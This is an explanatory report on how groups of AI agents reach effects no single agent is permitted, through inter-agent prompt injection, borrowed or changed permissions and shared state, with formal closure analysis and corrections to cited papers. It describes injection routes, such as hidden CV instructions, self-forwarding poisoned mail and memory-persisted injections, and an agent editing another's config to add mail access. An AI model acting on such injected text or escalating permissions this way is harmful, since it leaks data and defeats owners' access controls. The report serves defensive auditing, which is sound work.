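# How groups of AI agents gain capabilities through prompt injection and shared state

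## Agents, permissions and the ways a group can do more than its members

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as e-mail, a database or a command line. Companies now run agents in groups and often give each one only the tools its work requires, so that the agent that reads incoming mail, for example, has no access to the payment system. This limits the harm any single agent can do. But agents send each other text and work on the same files, and a language model may act on whatever text it reads, so two agents can sometimes cause an effect that neither could cause alone. Anyone assessing such a system therefore needs to know what the group can do together as well as what each agent is permitted to do.

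### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each turn of the loop, software around the model typically assembles a text from the agent's standing instructions (its system prompt), relevant files and the history of the task. The model reads the text and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the next turn begins.

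A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at one turn. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a window of 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Text beyond that limit is dropped, so the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory before it starts work. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes the conversation inside the window from two stores outside it: databases that the agent searches for relevant passages, and notes and configuration files that persist between sessions. Text in either store can remain after the session in which it was written, and another agent may read it later.

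The model itself only produces text. A request to delete a file has no effect unless the surrounding software executes it, and the software can refuse. A permission, accordingly, is an operation that the surrounding system lets an agent carry out directly. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, write a turn of the loop as a function:

(T, r) = agent(c, E)

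Here c is the agent's context, and E is whatever has just arrived, such as a user's question, the result of a tool or a passage from a database. T is the set of actions the agent requests, and r is its reply in ordinary language. The formula puts all incoming material in E, whoever wrote it. T includes messages to other agents as well as tool calls, so writing to another agent is an action in the same sense as sending an e-mail.

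### Orchestrators, sub-agents and what they share

Most groups have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator typically starts three to five sub-agents, which search in parallel and return their findings. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, also has sub-agents. According to its documentation, each has its own context window and system prompt, specific tools and independent permissions.

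Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a looser arrangement, still experimental and off by default, in which "teammates" write to each other directly. Each teammate has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's disk, and the team keeps a common task list from which members claim work. A channel is any path by which one agent's output can influence what another agent does, and the mailbox is a simple example. The task list is shared state, which means memory, files, settings or message boards that more than one agent can read and at least one can change. Shared state is also a channel, though often a slow one, because the agent that wrote an entry may have stopped long before another reads it.

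Restricting an agent's tools does not necessarily stop it from communicating. When a teammate runs inside the user's main terminal, Claude Code lets it keep its messaging tool even if the owner has listed that tool as forbidden. This is practical because a teammate that cannot report back is of little use. But an owner who reads only the list of forbidden tools will think the agent is more isolated than it is.

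Some systems hardly separate permissions at all. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of them limits by default what a sub-agent can do with the authority it receives. Developers have to add those limits themselves. The finding deserves some caution because both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, and because they ran only LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. If it holds, a developer who passes one broad credential to all the sub-agents has a group in which every member can already do everything the credential allows. What the members can do together becomes an interesting question only once somebody has divided the permissions between them.

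### Three meanings of "capability"

Writers on this subject use "capability" in at least three senses. In AI research it usually means a skill, such as finding bugs or translating Finnish, which researchers measure with tests. Cai and colleagues use it for permissions. Each agent in their model has a set of capabilities, with entries for creating a sub-agent, terminating one, exchanging messages and talking to the user. In computer security the word has an older and narrower meaning, an unforgeable reference that grants its holder a specific permission. This is most clearly called a capability token, though it is unrelated to the tokens in a context window. Dantuluri and Sundi point to modern versions, including the "macaroon", which lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them.

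In this report, a capability is an effect that an agent or group can bring about in a given system, directly or through others. It depends on both skills and permissions. An agent that drafts flawless payment orders but has no access to the bank cannot pay anyone until another agent with access starts acting on its drafts. An auditor can read permissions from a settings file but has to infer capabilities.

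A group gain is then a capability that a group has and that none of its members has alone. If C stands for the set of capabilities, the gain of two agents a and b is

C({a, b}) \ (C({a}) ∪ C({b})),

that is, everything the pair can bring about, minus what either could bring about without the other.

### Why a model may obey text that it was only meant to read

Channels between agents would matter much less if models could reliably tell instructions from information, as conventional software often can. Attackers could once type a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a web form and have the database execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

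David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that a language model has no internal separation between instructions and data. The model receives one stretch of text and predicts how it continues. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him, and the model may treat that line as part of its instructions. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to give priority to its real instructions or by marking the CV as data. These measures only make the model more likely to ignore the hidden line, so an attacker can keep rephrasing it until it works. Ji and colleagues tested this on SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes a model to resist such attacks. In a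 simulated smart home, they combined the owner's harmless request to hear a guest's messages with a guest's demand to open the front door, and they report that the attack remained highly feasible.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author had no right to instruct it. In direct injection, the attacker sends the text to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it somewhere the model will fetch it, such as a web page, an email or a CV. Inter-agent prompt injection reaches an agent through another agent's output. The hostile text may have started on a web page, but the agent that acts on it never visited the page and sees only the other agent's message.

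David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. The indirect form entered the literature a year later in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out there that researchers had so far assumed the attacker was the person typing. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. Invisible instructions on a web page steered the assistant, and prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them worked when they came from a page.

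Two of the demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues involve more than one model or more than one session. In one, a mail assistant read a poisoned message, looked up the user's address book and forwarded the message to the contacts, so that models reading their inboxes would also receive it. In the other, a model stored part of an injection in its long-term memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, and the injection took effect again. Greshake and colleagues also noted that a model could write an injection into memory shared with other applications. The demonstrations used 2023 models and, in the mock applications, prepared content, so they show that these routes existed but are weak evidence of how often they would work today.

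### The confused deputy

People working in computer security knew about the underlying problem long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, was stored in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file for their debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory.

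The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check had worked as its designers intended. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to ask it to write there. Refusing only the billing file is not enough, because other sensitive files are stored beside it and the staff will add more. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody else later granted the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and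 the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's own solution is the capability token. The user gives the compiler a token for his output file instead of a name, and the token identifies the file and grants the right to write to it. A user who has no token for the billing file can't direct the compiler's output there.

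A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. An agent that reads outside text and holds useful permissions fits this description well. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the problem in similar terms, as an agent using authority it has in a way nobody intended. David C goes further and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks designers can limit the damage but cannot cure the confusion. The compiler example largely supports this view, because the compiler could be misled only through the file name it accepted, while any sentence in an agent's context can mislead it. Tokens still help because they limit what a misled agent can access. But an agent that answers customers needs permission to send mail, and a token that grants this permission also lets it send a message dictated by a stranger.

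### Four kinds of group gain

The ways in which agents gain from each other fall into four kinds.

1. Combination: one agent can read a password but has no internet access, another can send web requests, and once the password passes from the reader to the sender it can leave the company.
2. Borrowed permission: an agent that reads customers' mail but cannot issue refunds gets the billing agent to issue one.
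3. Changed permission: an agent that can edit configuration files adds e-mail to the tools of an agent that had none.
4. Passed-on method or information: one agent works out how to make a stubborn tool do its job and writes the trick into the common notes, after which every agent can use it.

Ji and colleagues describe precedents on Android phones for both combination and borrowed permission. In a colluding attack, an app that can read mail credentials passes them to another app that has internet access. In a confused deputy attack, an app without permission to read the phone's location gets it through the system's settings app, which has that permission. The same distinction applies to agents. In combination, each agent contributes its own permission to a joint result, and may do so without being misled. When one agent borrows another's permission, the borrower's text determines what the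 other agent does.

Borrowed permission fits the definition of group gain, even though the billing agent can issue refunds by itself, because the effect includes who chose it. The billing agent never reads strangers' mail, and the mail agent, which does, cannot issue refunds. They can issue a refund that a stranger decided on only by acting together. This gain does not show up in a list of effects that records "issues refunds" but not at whose request.

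Suppose an auditor pools the permissions of all agents into one list. The list doesn't change when agents combine their permissions or when one borrows another's, because reading the password, sending the web request and issuing the refund are already on it. The auditor still needs to know which permissions can work together and who can trigger them. Part of that can be computed from the list, and the set of everything reachable in this way is called its closure. When one agent changes another's permissions, the list itself grows, so the closure has to be computed again. A list that records only which permissions exist somewhere in the system may not show this growth, since the mail tool may already be on it, but a list of each agent's permissions would gain the entry "this agent may send mail". Passing on a method normally adds no entry, but it lets agents use a permission they already had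 to achieve an effect they previously couldn't. Passing on a password can be an exception, because the agent that learns it may gain an operation that nobody granted it.

Ordinary products contain what an agent would need to change another agent's permissions. In Claude Code, a plain text file defines each custom sub-agent, including its instructions and its list of tools. When somebody edits the file, the program normally detects the change within a few seconds, and the sub-agent's next task runs under the new definition without a restart. Anthropic documents this as a convenience and describes no attack. But an agent with permission to write to the folder that holds these files could change what another agent may do, unless the session's other controls prevent it.

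### Which gains the owner wanted

People build teams of agents because a group can do more than its members, so this gain is not a malfunction. Anthropic reports that in an internal test of mid-2025 models, its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. When asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, the team split up the work and found them, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. Part of the advantage comes from using more tokens. Multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate browsing test, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

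An agent can also help others by passing on a method. The company built an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Agents that later used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A rewritten description could equally make later agents perform worse, or include instructions to do something their owner never asked for.

Whether a group gain is a problem therefore depends on whether the owner authorised it, and products already set limits of this kind. Claude Code lets separate sessions on one machine exchange messages. Anthropic describes sharing findings as a main use, and says the model sometimes does this on its own initiative. MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* (2026) reports the company's assurance that an incoming message cannot by itself approve a permission request or change a session's settings.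 That rules out the simplest form of changed permission, but borrowed permission remains possible within limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a message mentions a file, the receiving session can still open it with its own tools, as far as its own permissions allow.

Ji and colleagues use a much stricter standard. They count any action, including a message between agents, as a privilege escalation if it falls outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. This single definition covers every kind of misuse, but it also covers a good deal of harmless waste, such as the fifty sub-agents that early versions of Anthropic's research system started for a simple question. Ji and colleagues also concede that the minimal set is often unknown in advance. An owner can more easily list forbidden effects, meaning outcomes that must not occur whichever agents cause them, such as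 customer data leaving the company or a payment that no employee approved. Such a list is short enough to check a system against, though it will only contain outcomes that somebody thought of.

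## Computing a group's reach from a fixed list of permissions

An assessment of a group starts from three lists: each agent's permissions, the effects the owner forbids, and the combination rules, which define what becomes possible once certain capabilities are present. These lists form a static capability model, because the permissions and rules do not change while the system runs. An auditor can use the lists to compute the closure, which is everything the group can reach, and then check it for forbidden effects.

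*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes such a model and proves that two agents that each pass this check can fail it together. The model is easiest to follow through the example of a telephone company's customer service in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026).

### Writing down the permissions and the rules

The telephone company's system has twelve capabilities. Spera uses "capability" for both the permissions an agent starts with and the effects it reaches through them. Two of the twelve are forbidden, changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk. Six rules connect the capabilities.

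| Rule | Preconditions (all required) | Results |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | classify the customer's request | read billing history; query service plans |
| h2 | classify the request; look up the customer | read payment data |
| h3 | read billing history; check eligibility for a credit | apply a credit |
| h4 | query service plans; check eligibility for a plan | start or upgrade a service |
| h5 | look up the customer | log a dispute; check eligibility for a credit; check eligibility for a plan |
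| h6 | read billing history; read payment data | export account data in bulk (forbidden) |

The company runs three agents, and all of them may classify requests and look up customers. The billing agent may also read billing history, log disputes and check eligibility for credits. The service agent may query plans and check eligibility for them, and the payment agent may read payment data.

No rule leads to the permission to change payment details, and none of the three agents holds it outright, so the group cannot reach it. The group can reach the bulk export through h6, but that rule reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the list. Reading two kinds of record does not send data anywhere, so another auditor might have added a permission to send data as a third precondition. The computation takes every rule as given, so a missing or mistaken rule can make the result wrong. Spera proposes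 extracting the rules from logs of past sessions, but concedes that rare combinations, which are the most likely to be dangerous, may need deliberate probing.

### Computing the closure

Spera calls the list of rules a capability hypergraph. In a directed hypergraph, an arrow can start from several points, whereas an arrow in an ordinary graph runs from one point to one other point. V is the set of capabilities, and each rule is a pair (S, T), where S is the set of preconditions and T the set of results. A rule fires only when every element of S is present. It then adds every element of T and removes nothing. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and, for every rule, contains T whenever it contains S.

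One could compute it by going through all the rules again and again until a full pass adds nothing. Spera uses a faster method, which keeps a worklist of capabilities still to process:

1. Give each rule a counter equal to its number of preconditions.
2. Put the starting capabilities on the worklist and mark them as reached.
3. Take one capability off the worklist and subtract one from the counter of every rule that requires it.
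4. When a counter falls to zero, mark the rule's results as reached and put the new ones on the worklist.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the worklist is empty.

Let n be the number of capabilities, m the number of rules, and k the largest number of preconditions in any one rule. Each capability enters the worklist at most once, and each counter falls at most k times, so the running time grows at most in proportion to n + mk, written O(n + mk). This leaves out the work of adding results, which is small unless a rule has very many results. For the telephone company, n + mk is 12 + 6 × 2 = 24, and a computer would process thousands of capabilities without noticeable delay.

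For the billing agent, the method finds that the closure contains the forbidden export. Processing "classify the request" fires h1, which adds the query of service plans. Processing "look up the customer" then brings the counter of h2 to zero, which gives the agent access to payment data. The agent already had the billing history, so when the algorithm processes the payment data, h6 fires and adds the export.

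Spera describes this agent as safe. The example was supposed to show that the billing agent and the payment agent can reach the export only together. Under the printed rules, however, each of the three agents can reach it alone, because permission to classify requests and look up customers is enough to trigger h1 and h2, which together supply everything h6 requires. These two permissions lead to eleven of the twelve capabilities, all except changing payment details. The paper gives two different closures for the billing agent, and both leave out the payment data.

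The example works if the company drops h2 and no longer lets the payment agent classify requests. The billing agent then cannot reach payment data, and the payment agent cannot reach billing history. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can reach the export. The mistake shows how easily a person reading a table of twelve capabilities and six rules can overlook a two-step chain that a program following the rules will find.

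### Two safe agents, one unsafe pair

The theorem that the telephone example was meant to illustrate has a much smaller proof, and that proof is sound. Take three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, with f forbidden, and a single rule:

({u₁, u₂}, {f})

One agent has u₁ and the other has u₂. In the case of the leaked password from the previous section, u₁ would be reading the password, u₂ sending web requests, and f the password leaving the company. The closures are

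cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Neither agent can fire the rule alone, because the first lacks u₂ and the second lacks u₁, so both are safe. When they pool what they have, both preconditions are present and the rule yields f, so the group gain is {f}. Spera calls this the non-compositionality of safety, meaning that the union of two safe sets may be unsafe.

This cannot happen if every rule has exactly one precondition. Suppose the pair reaches f under such rules. Some rule produced f from a single capability, which was either there at the start or came from another single capability, and so on back to a permission that one of the agents held at the start. That agent could have followed the whole chain without the other. So for rules with one precondition

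cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

and a pair of safe agents is always safe. Spera states the equation only for agents whose closures do not overlap, but the argument works without that condition.

The difference matters when drawing a system as boxes and arrows. In an ordinary diagram, an arrow from "read password" to "password leaves the company" means that reading is sufficient. An auditor who draws the arrow will wrongly flag an agent that can only read, but leaving it out omits the leak. Adding a box for "both permissions present" works only if everyone understands that the box needs all its incoming arrows, which effectively makes the diagram a hypergraph.

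Restricting individual agents can prevent the failure, so Spera goes too far in concluding that better design of the individual components cannot repair it. The theorem shows only that it is not enough to check whether each agent can reach f by itself. An owner could instead check that no agent holds u₁, and any group of agents that pass this check would be unable to reach f through this rule. But then no agent could read the password, which may be some agent's job. If the work requires both permissions somewhere in the system, the owner has to check the group as a whole.

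Spera says that people in security have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades, and the colluding Android apps that Ji and colleagues cite are one case of it. The paper claims that its formal treatment of the problem for systems of AI agents is new, and it uses the smallest possible example. The example needs at least three capabilities, because with only two, forbidding one leaves nothing to combine the other with.

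### Minimal unsafe sets

A closure shows that a group is unsafe but does not immediately show which permissions to separate. Spera therefore defines a minimal unsafe set as a set of capabilities whose closure contains a forbidden effect, but which becomes safe if any one capability is removed. The three-capability example has two such sets, {u₁, u₂} and {f}. The set {f} qualifies because an agent given f directly needs no other capability.

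A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled permissions contain at least one minimal unsafe set. This holds because removing capabilities never enlarges a closure. If a pool is unsafe, we can remove capabilities one at a time, keeping the remainder unsafe, until we reach a minimal unsafe set. Conversely, if a pool contains a minimal unsafe set, its closure includes everything that set leads to, so the pool is unsafe. Every part of a safe group is also safe, so within the model a safe group needs a new check whenever an agent joins but never when one leaves.

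The test only works with a complete list of minimal unsafe sets, and the one for the telephone company is incomplete. Spera prints two: reading billing history together with reading payment data, and changing payment details. Under the printed rules there are three more:

- classifying requests together with looking up customers;
- classifying requests together with reading payment data;
- the bulk export itself, held as a permission.

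The omission affects the session Spera traces as a demonstration. At the second step, the session has only the permissions to classify requests and look up customers. The paper lists a closure that contains both billing history and payment data, but marks the step as safe because the session's permissions include neither of the two printed sets. Later, the payment agent tries to join. The check blocks it, removes its access to payment data, and admits it with its two remaining permissions, which are enough for the export on their own.

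Checking whether a given set B is minimal unsafe takes |B| + 1 closure computations, each of them fast. The first confirms that the closure of B contains a forbidden effect. The rest remove each element of B in turn and confirm that the closure of the remaining elements contains none. This conflicts with Spera's claim that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, a possibility most computer scientists consider unlikely.

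No method can always list all the minimal unsafe sets quickly, because there can be too many of them. Suppose a forbidden effect requires r intermediate results, and an agent can obtain the i-th result from either aᵢ or bᵢ. Choosing one source for each result gives a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2ʳ such sets. With twenty results, the system has only 61 capabilities and 41 rules but more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

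An auditor rarely needs the full list of minimal unsafe sets. To check whether a particular group is safe, the auditor can pool its permissions and compute one closure. If the group is unsafe, removing permissions one at a time yields one minimal unsafe set, with at most one more closure per permission in the pool. The owner can then separate or withdraw something in that set and run the computation again. Spera's plan to compute the full list in advance makes most sense where groups form and dissolve constantly and the list is short.

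### Adding permissions one at a time

Permissions also change when developers connect new tools, each of which adds a rule (S, T) to the model. If the closure already contains all of S, the computation adds T and continues from there. Otherwise, the closure stays the same for now. Spera treats a successful prompt injection the same way, as a rule that an attacker adds during the session.

Spera defines a near-miss frontier to help owners decide what else to grant. It contains the capabilities that are the only missing precondition of some rule and that the agent could acquire without reaching anything forbidden. An auditor can use the underlying idea to list the rules that lack one precondition and find the grant that would complete each. In the repaired telephone example, payment data is the only precondition of h6 that the billing agent lacks, so nobody should give it that permission.

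Spera then claims that every safe grant appears on the frontier. The three-capability example refutes this. An agent with no permissions can safely receive u₁, but u₁ is not on the frontier because the rule lacks two preconditions before the grant. The error is the proof's assumption that a closure can grow only when a rule fires, when it also grows by the granted permission itself. This gap is unfortunate for a safety check because granting u₁ leaves the agent one step away from f. Recomputing the closure of the whole group for every proposed grant is more reliable.

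The same example contradicts another of Spera's theorems, which says that the number of capabilities a closure gains is submodular. A submodular function has diminishing returns, so adding an item to a set never brings more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. Starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each gain one capability alone, but together they gain three. So u₂ adds one capability to the empty set and two when u₁ is already present, which is an increasing return.

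Spera uses the claim to guarantee that a greedy procedure, which at each step grants whatever adds the most, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Without submodularity, the guarantee does not hold. Suppose u₁ and u₂ jointly lead to a hundred further capabilities, while w₁ and w₂ each lead to one, and the owner may grant two permissions. The greedy procedure picks w₁ and w₂ and gains four capabilities, while picking u₁ and u₂ would have gained 102. The telephone paper uses the same guarantee to support a method for choosing which offers to show customers, so the proof for that method fails too.

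This does not affect the theorem about unsafe pairs, whose proof uses only the three closures written out above. The failure of submodularity was to be expected, because a group gain means that the agents can reach more together than they can separately. The other claims need to be corrected before anyone builds on them.

### The same computation in Datalog

An auditor does not have to write new software to compute a closure. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, shows that the model is equivalent to the propositional part of Datalog, a rule language that database researchers have studied since long before language models. "Propositional" means that the rules contain no variables, only fixed statements. Each capability v becomes a statement has(v), and the rule in the three-capability example becomes

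has(u₁) ∧ has(u₂) ⇒ has(f)

where ∧ means "and". One more rule, has(f) ⇒ forbidden, marks the effect that must not occur. The agents' permissions are the starting facts. A Datalog system derives everything that follows from them, and what it derives is the closure. The translation works in the other direction too, so any propositional Datalog program can be read as a capability hypergraph.

Spera acknowledges that the connection between rules with joint preconditions and this kind of logic is long established. It is useful for an assessment because Datalog systems can update their conclusions after a small change without starting over, and can record which starting facts led to a conclusion. When the computation finds a forbidden export, the auditor can see which permissions produced it.

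The equivalence also means that new facts can add conclusions to the model but never withdraw them. The model therefore cannot express a permission that expires or a rule such as "the agent may pay unless an employee has objected". An auditor can err on the side of caution by leaving out the exception and treating the payment as always possible, but may then find a danger that the running system prevents.

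### How common joint preconditions are

Spera looked for steps with joint preconditions, meaning steps that require two things at once, in 900 trajectories, which are records of the steps in tasks that use several tools. At least one such step appeared in 42.6% of the trajectories (95% confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The theorem would matter little if these steps were rare. The trajectories came from two public collections made for testing language models. Steps with joint preconditions appeared in 47.4% of the 500 trajectories from ToolBench G3 and 36.5% of the 400 from TaskBench.

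TaskBench comes with labelled diagrams of which tool depends on which, so the count there uses labels made by others. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies. Two people labelled a tenth of the trajectories by hand and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement does not establish how often the program was right. Spera concedes that the program may systematically count too many or too few, and the confidence interval does not account for this. Spera announces a validation on four collections but lists the other two, AgentBench and Gorilla, as pending.

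These figures describe how tasks are structured. A typical joint precondition is that a travel assistant needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. The trajectories contain no attacks, and they do not record separate agents pooling permissions to reach a forbidden effect. They make it plausible that rules with joint preconditions are common enough to belong in a model, but they do not show how often such rules lead to harm. The Datalog paper presents the 42.6% as a share of sessions at the telephone company, although it comes from the two public collections.

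Spera also compared planning programs. When parts of the task finished at different times, a planner that followed a conventional workflow started steps before all their preconditions were met in 38.2% of the cases with joint preconditions. A planner based on ordinary graphs did so in 21.4%. The hypergraph planner never did, because by definition it can't start a step until all its preconditions are met, and Spera presents that run only as a check that the software works. Starting a step too early is a scheduling error and isn't necessarily dangerous.

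Spera works for Minerva CQ, and the first paper declares a provisional patent on its methods. The telephone paper projects a net value of $20.7 million a year for a large operator without any measurement from a live system. Readers can check the proof about unsafe pairs in a minute, but they have to trust Spera on the empirical figures, at least until somebody else repeats the count.

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, provides some evidence closer to actual attacks. It also represents dangerous combinations as hyperedges, but gives each one a weight. Its central example is an agent that has untrusted text in its context, access to private data and a way to send data out. The paper's defence intervenes when a tool call would complete a dangerous combination, and makes the least disruptive change to the call that it can find. Across three sets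 of tests, the defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. This supports using joint preconditions to spot dangerous tool calls, but the tests did not measure what a group gains when its permissions are divided among several agents.

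## What a fixed list leaves out, and why

A closure is only as reliable as the permissions and rules used to compute it, and problems begin when an auditor pools them. Spera's test for groups treats the pooled permissions and rules as if a single agent held them all, and it doesn't check whether the agents can reach each other.

The check can produce both false alarms and missed leaks. Suppose the agent that reads passwords works for the personnel department, the agent that sends web requests works for marketing, and the two exchange no messages and share no files. The check reports a leak because the pool contains both permissions, although the password has no path from one agent to the other. In another system, no agent may send mail, but one reads customer records and another may edit the folder that holds the agents' settings. The pool passes because no rule on the list connects editing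 with mail. If the second agent then adds a mail tool to the first, the first can send customer data out of the system.

Being stricter does not help, because the errors have different causes. The false alarm comes from not knowing which agents are connected, and the missed leak comes from a rule that nobody wrote down. A typical list leaves out five things:

1. effects that an agent brings about through another agent's permissions;
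2. permissions that change while the system runs;
3. agents that start while it runs;
4. information that passes through a shared object although no permission changes hands;
5. the chance that a model will act on a message.

Computer-security researchers had theories for the first four by 1979. The fifth is mostly a problem of language models.

### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do to an object it can access directly, and "authority" for the effects it can cause either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although his permissions haven't changed. Miller and Shapiro use "capability" more narrowly, for a reference that identifies an object and carries the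 permission to use it, which is the capability token of computer security.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), returned to access control, looking at separately written programs that must cooperate but may damage each other's work. It defined "permission" and "authority" informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues including Miller, proposed formal definitions.

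Bob's authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to Bob, and her passing the text on. An auditor can find the two permissions on a list that includes messages, but the list doesn't show how Alice behaves. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish two kinds of estimate. One uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every program does whatever it can. If this estimate rules out Bob getting the text, the result is reliable. Otherwise, he may or may not get it. The other also considers how some of the programs behave, so it can rule out more. For example, if Alice's code never forwards the file, Bob will not get it from her.

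They complain that for thirty years security researchers used only the first kind of estimate. Researchers treated every program as hostile, even programs written to restrict access, and so claimed to have proved that certain policies were impossible to enforce when programmers were already enforcing them.

The complaint is fair for ordinary programs but weaker for language models. An auditor can read a short program and establish that it never forwards a file. What a model forwards depends on the text in its context, which may include a message from Bob. Unless the software around the model restricts what it can send, the auditor must assume that Alice will pass the file on. For most agents, then, only the cautious estimate comes with a guarantee, and making it requires knowing who can write to whom. A list of tools may not show this, as with the Claude Code teammate that keeps its messaging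 tool even after the owner has forbidden it.

### Permissions that change during operation

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) presents a model in which permissions can change. The model has an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (typically a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

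In one of their examples, the owner of a file may give others any right to it except ownership. Sam creates two files, Code and Data. He lets Joe execute the first and read the second, which leaves the table like this:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The settings folder fits into this model with one more command, which enters "send" in an agent's row, in the column for the mail server, if another agent may write to that agent's settings. Once an auditor has written this command down, its consequences are easy to compute. With three agents, eight objects (counting the agents) and four kinds of right, the table has room for 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 entries. If the commands only add rights, each entry can be added at most once, and the calculation is an ordinary closure. The mathematics therefore doesn't force a fixed list to leave out changes of permission.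 They are usually left out because somebody has overlooked that write access to a folder can amount to the power to grant mail access.

Commands that delete rights are harder to handle because the order of events then matters, and 96 possible entries allow 2⁹⁶ different tables. An auditor can ignore deletions and accept some false alarms. Comparing the permissions before and after a session can miss rights that an agent held only briefly. Harrison and colleagues show this with a command for indirect reading, which enters a read right for a subject and immediately deletes it. The table is the same before and after, but the subject could briefly read the file. The comparison would miss an approval that an agent receives for a single task in the same way.

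### Agents created during operation

Harrison and colleagues asked whether a given right can ever leak, meaning appear in a cell where it was not supposed to be. If the number of subjects and objects is fixed, there are finitely many possible access matrices, and a program could in principle check every one the system can reach. If commands can create subjects and objects, the matrix can grow without limit. They proved that no algorithm can then answer the question for every system their model can describe. In the proof, the access matrix simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Subjects represent the squares of the machine's tape, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a particular state. An algorithm that always detected leaks could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine ever reaches a particular state, which is known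 to be impossible.

Miller and Shapiro point out that this result, which people often overinterpret, doesn't make every system impossible to analyse. They count at least three protection systems for which researchers have shown that the question can be decided. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs just one operation, but conceded that such systems are not very realistic. In such a system, a program could not create a file and become its owner in the same command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof of how hard this restricted case is, which wrongly assumed that rights in these systems only accumulate.

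A more useful restricted case, the take-grant model, appeared in the same year. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. Lipton and Snyder developed the model further in 1977. It represents a system as nodes joined by arrows, and each arrow carries one or more rights. A program with the "take" right to a node may copy any right that node has. If it has the "grant" right to a node, it may give that node any of its own rights. Programs may also create new nodes, choose what rights they have to them, and give up rights.

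When every node is an active program, the test is simple. One program can obtain a right that another holds exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. It seems odd that the direction should not matter. Suppose Sam can read a file called Data and has the right to take from Joe, while Joe has no rights over Sam. Sam can get what Joe has, but Joe apparently cannot get anything from Sam. Yet he can, if Sam cooperates:

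1. Joe creates a new node N, with the rights to take from it and grant to it.
2. Sam takes from Joe the right to grant to N.
3. Sam grants N the right to read Data.
4. Joe takes that right from N.

An auditor who listed all the nodes at the start would not have found N. For two agents, N could be a folder that one creates and both can use.

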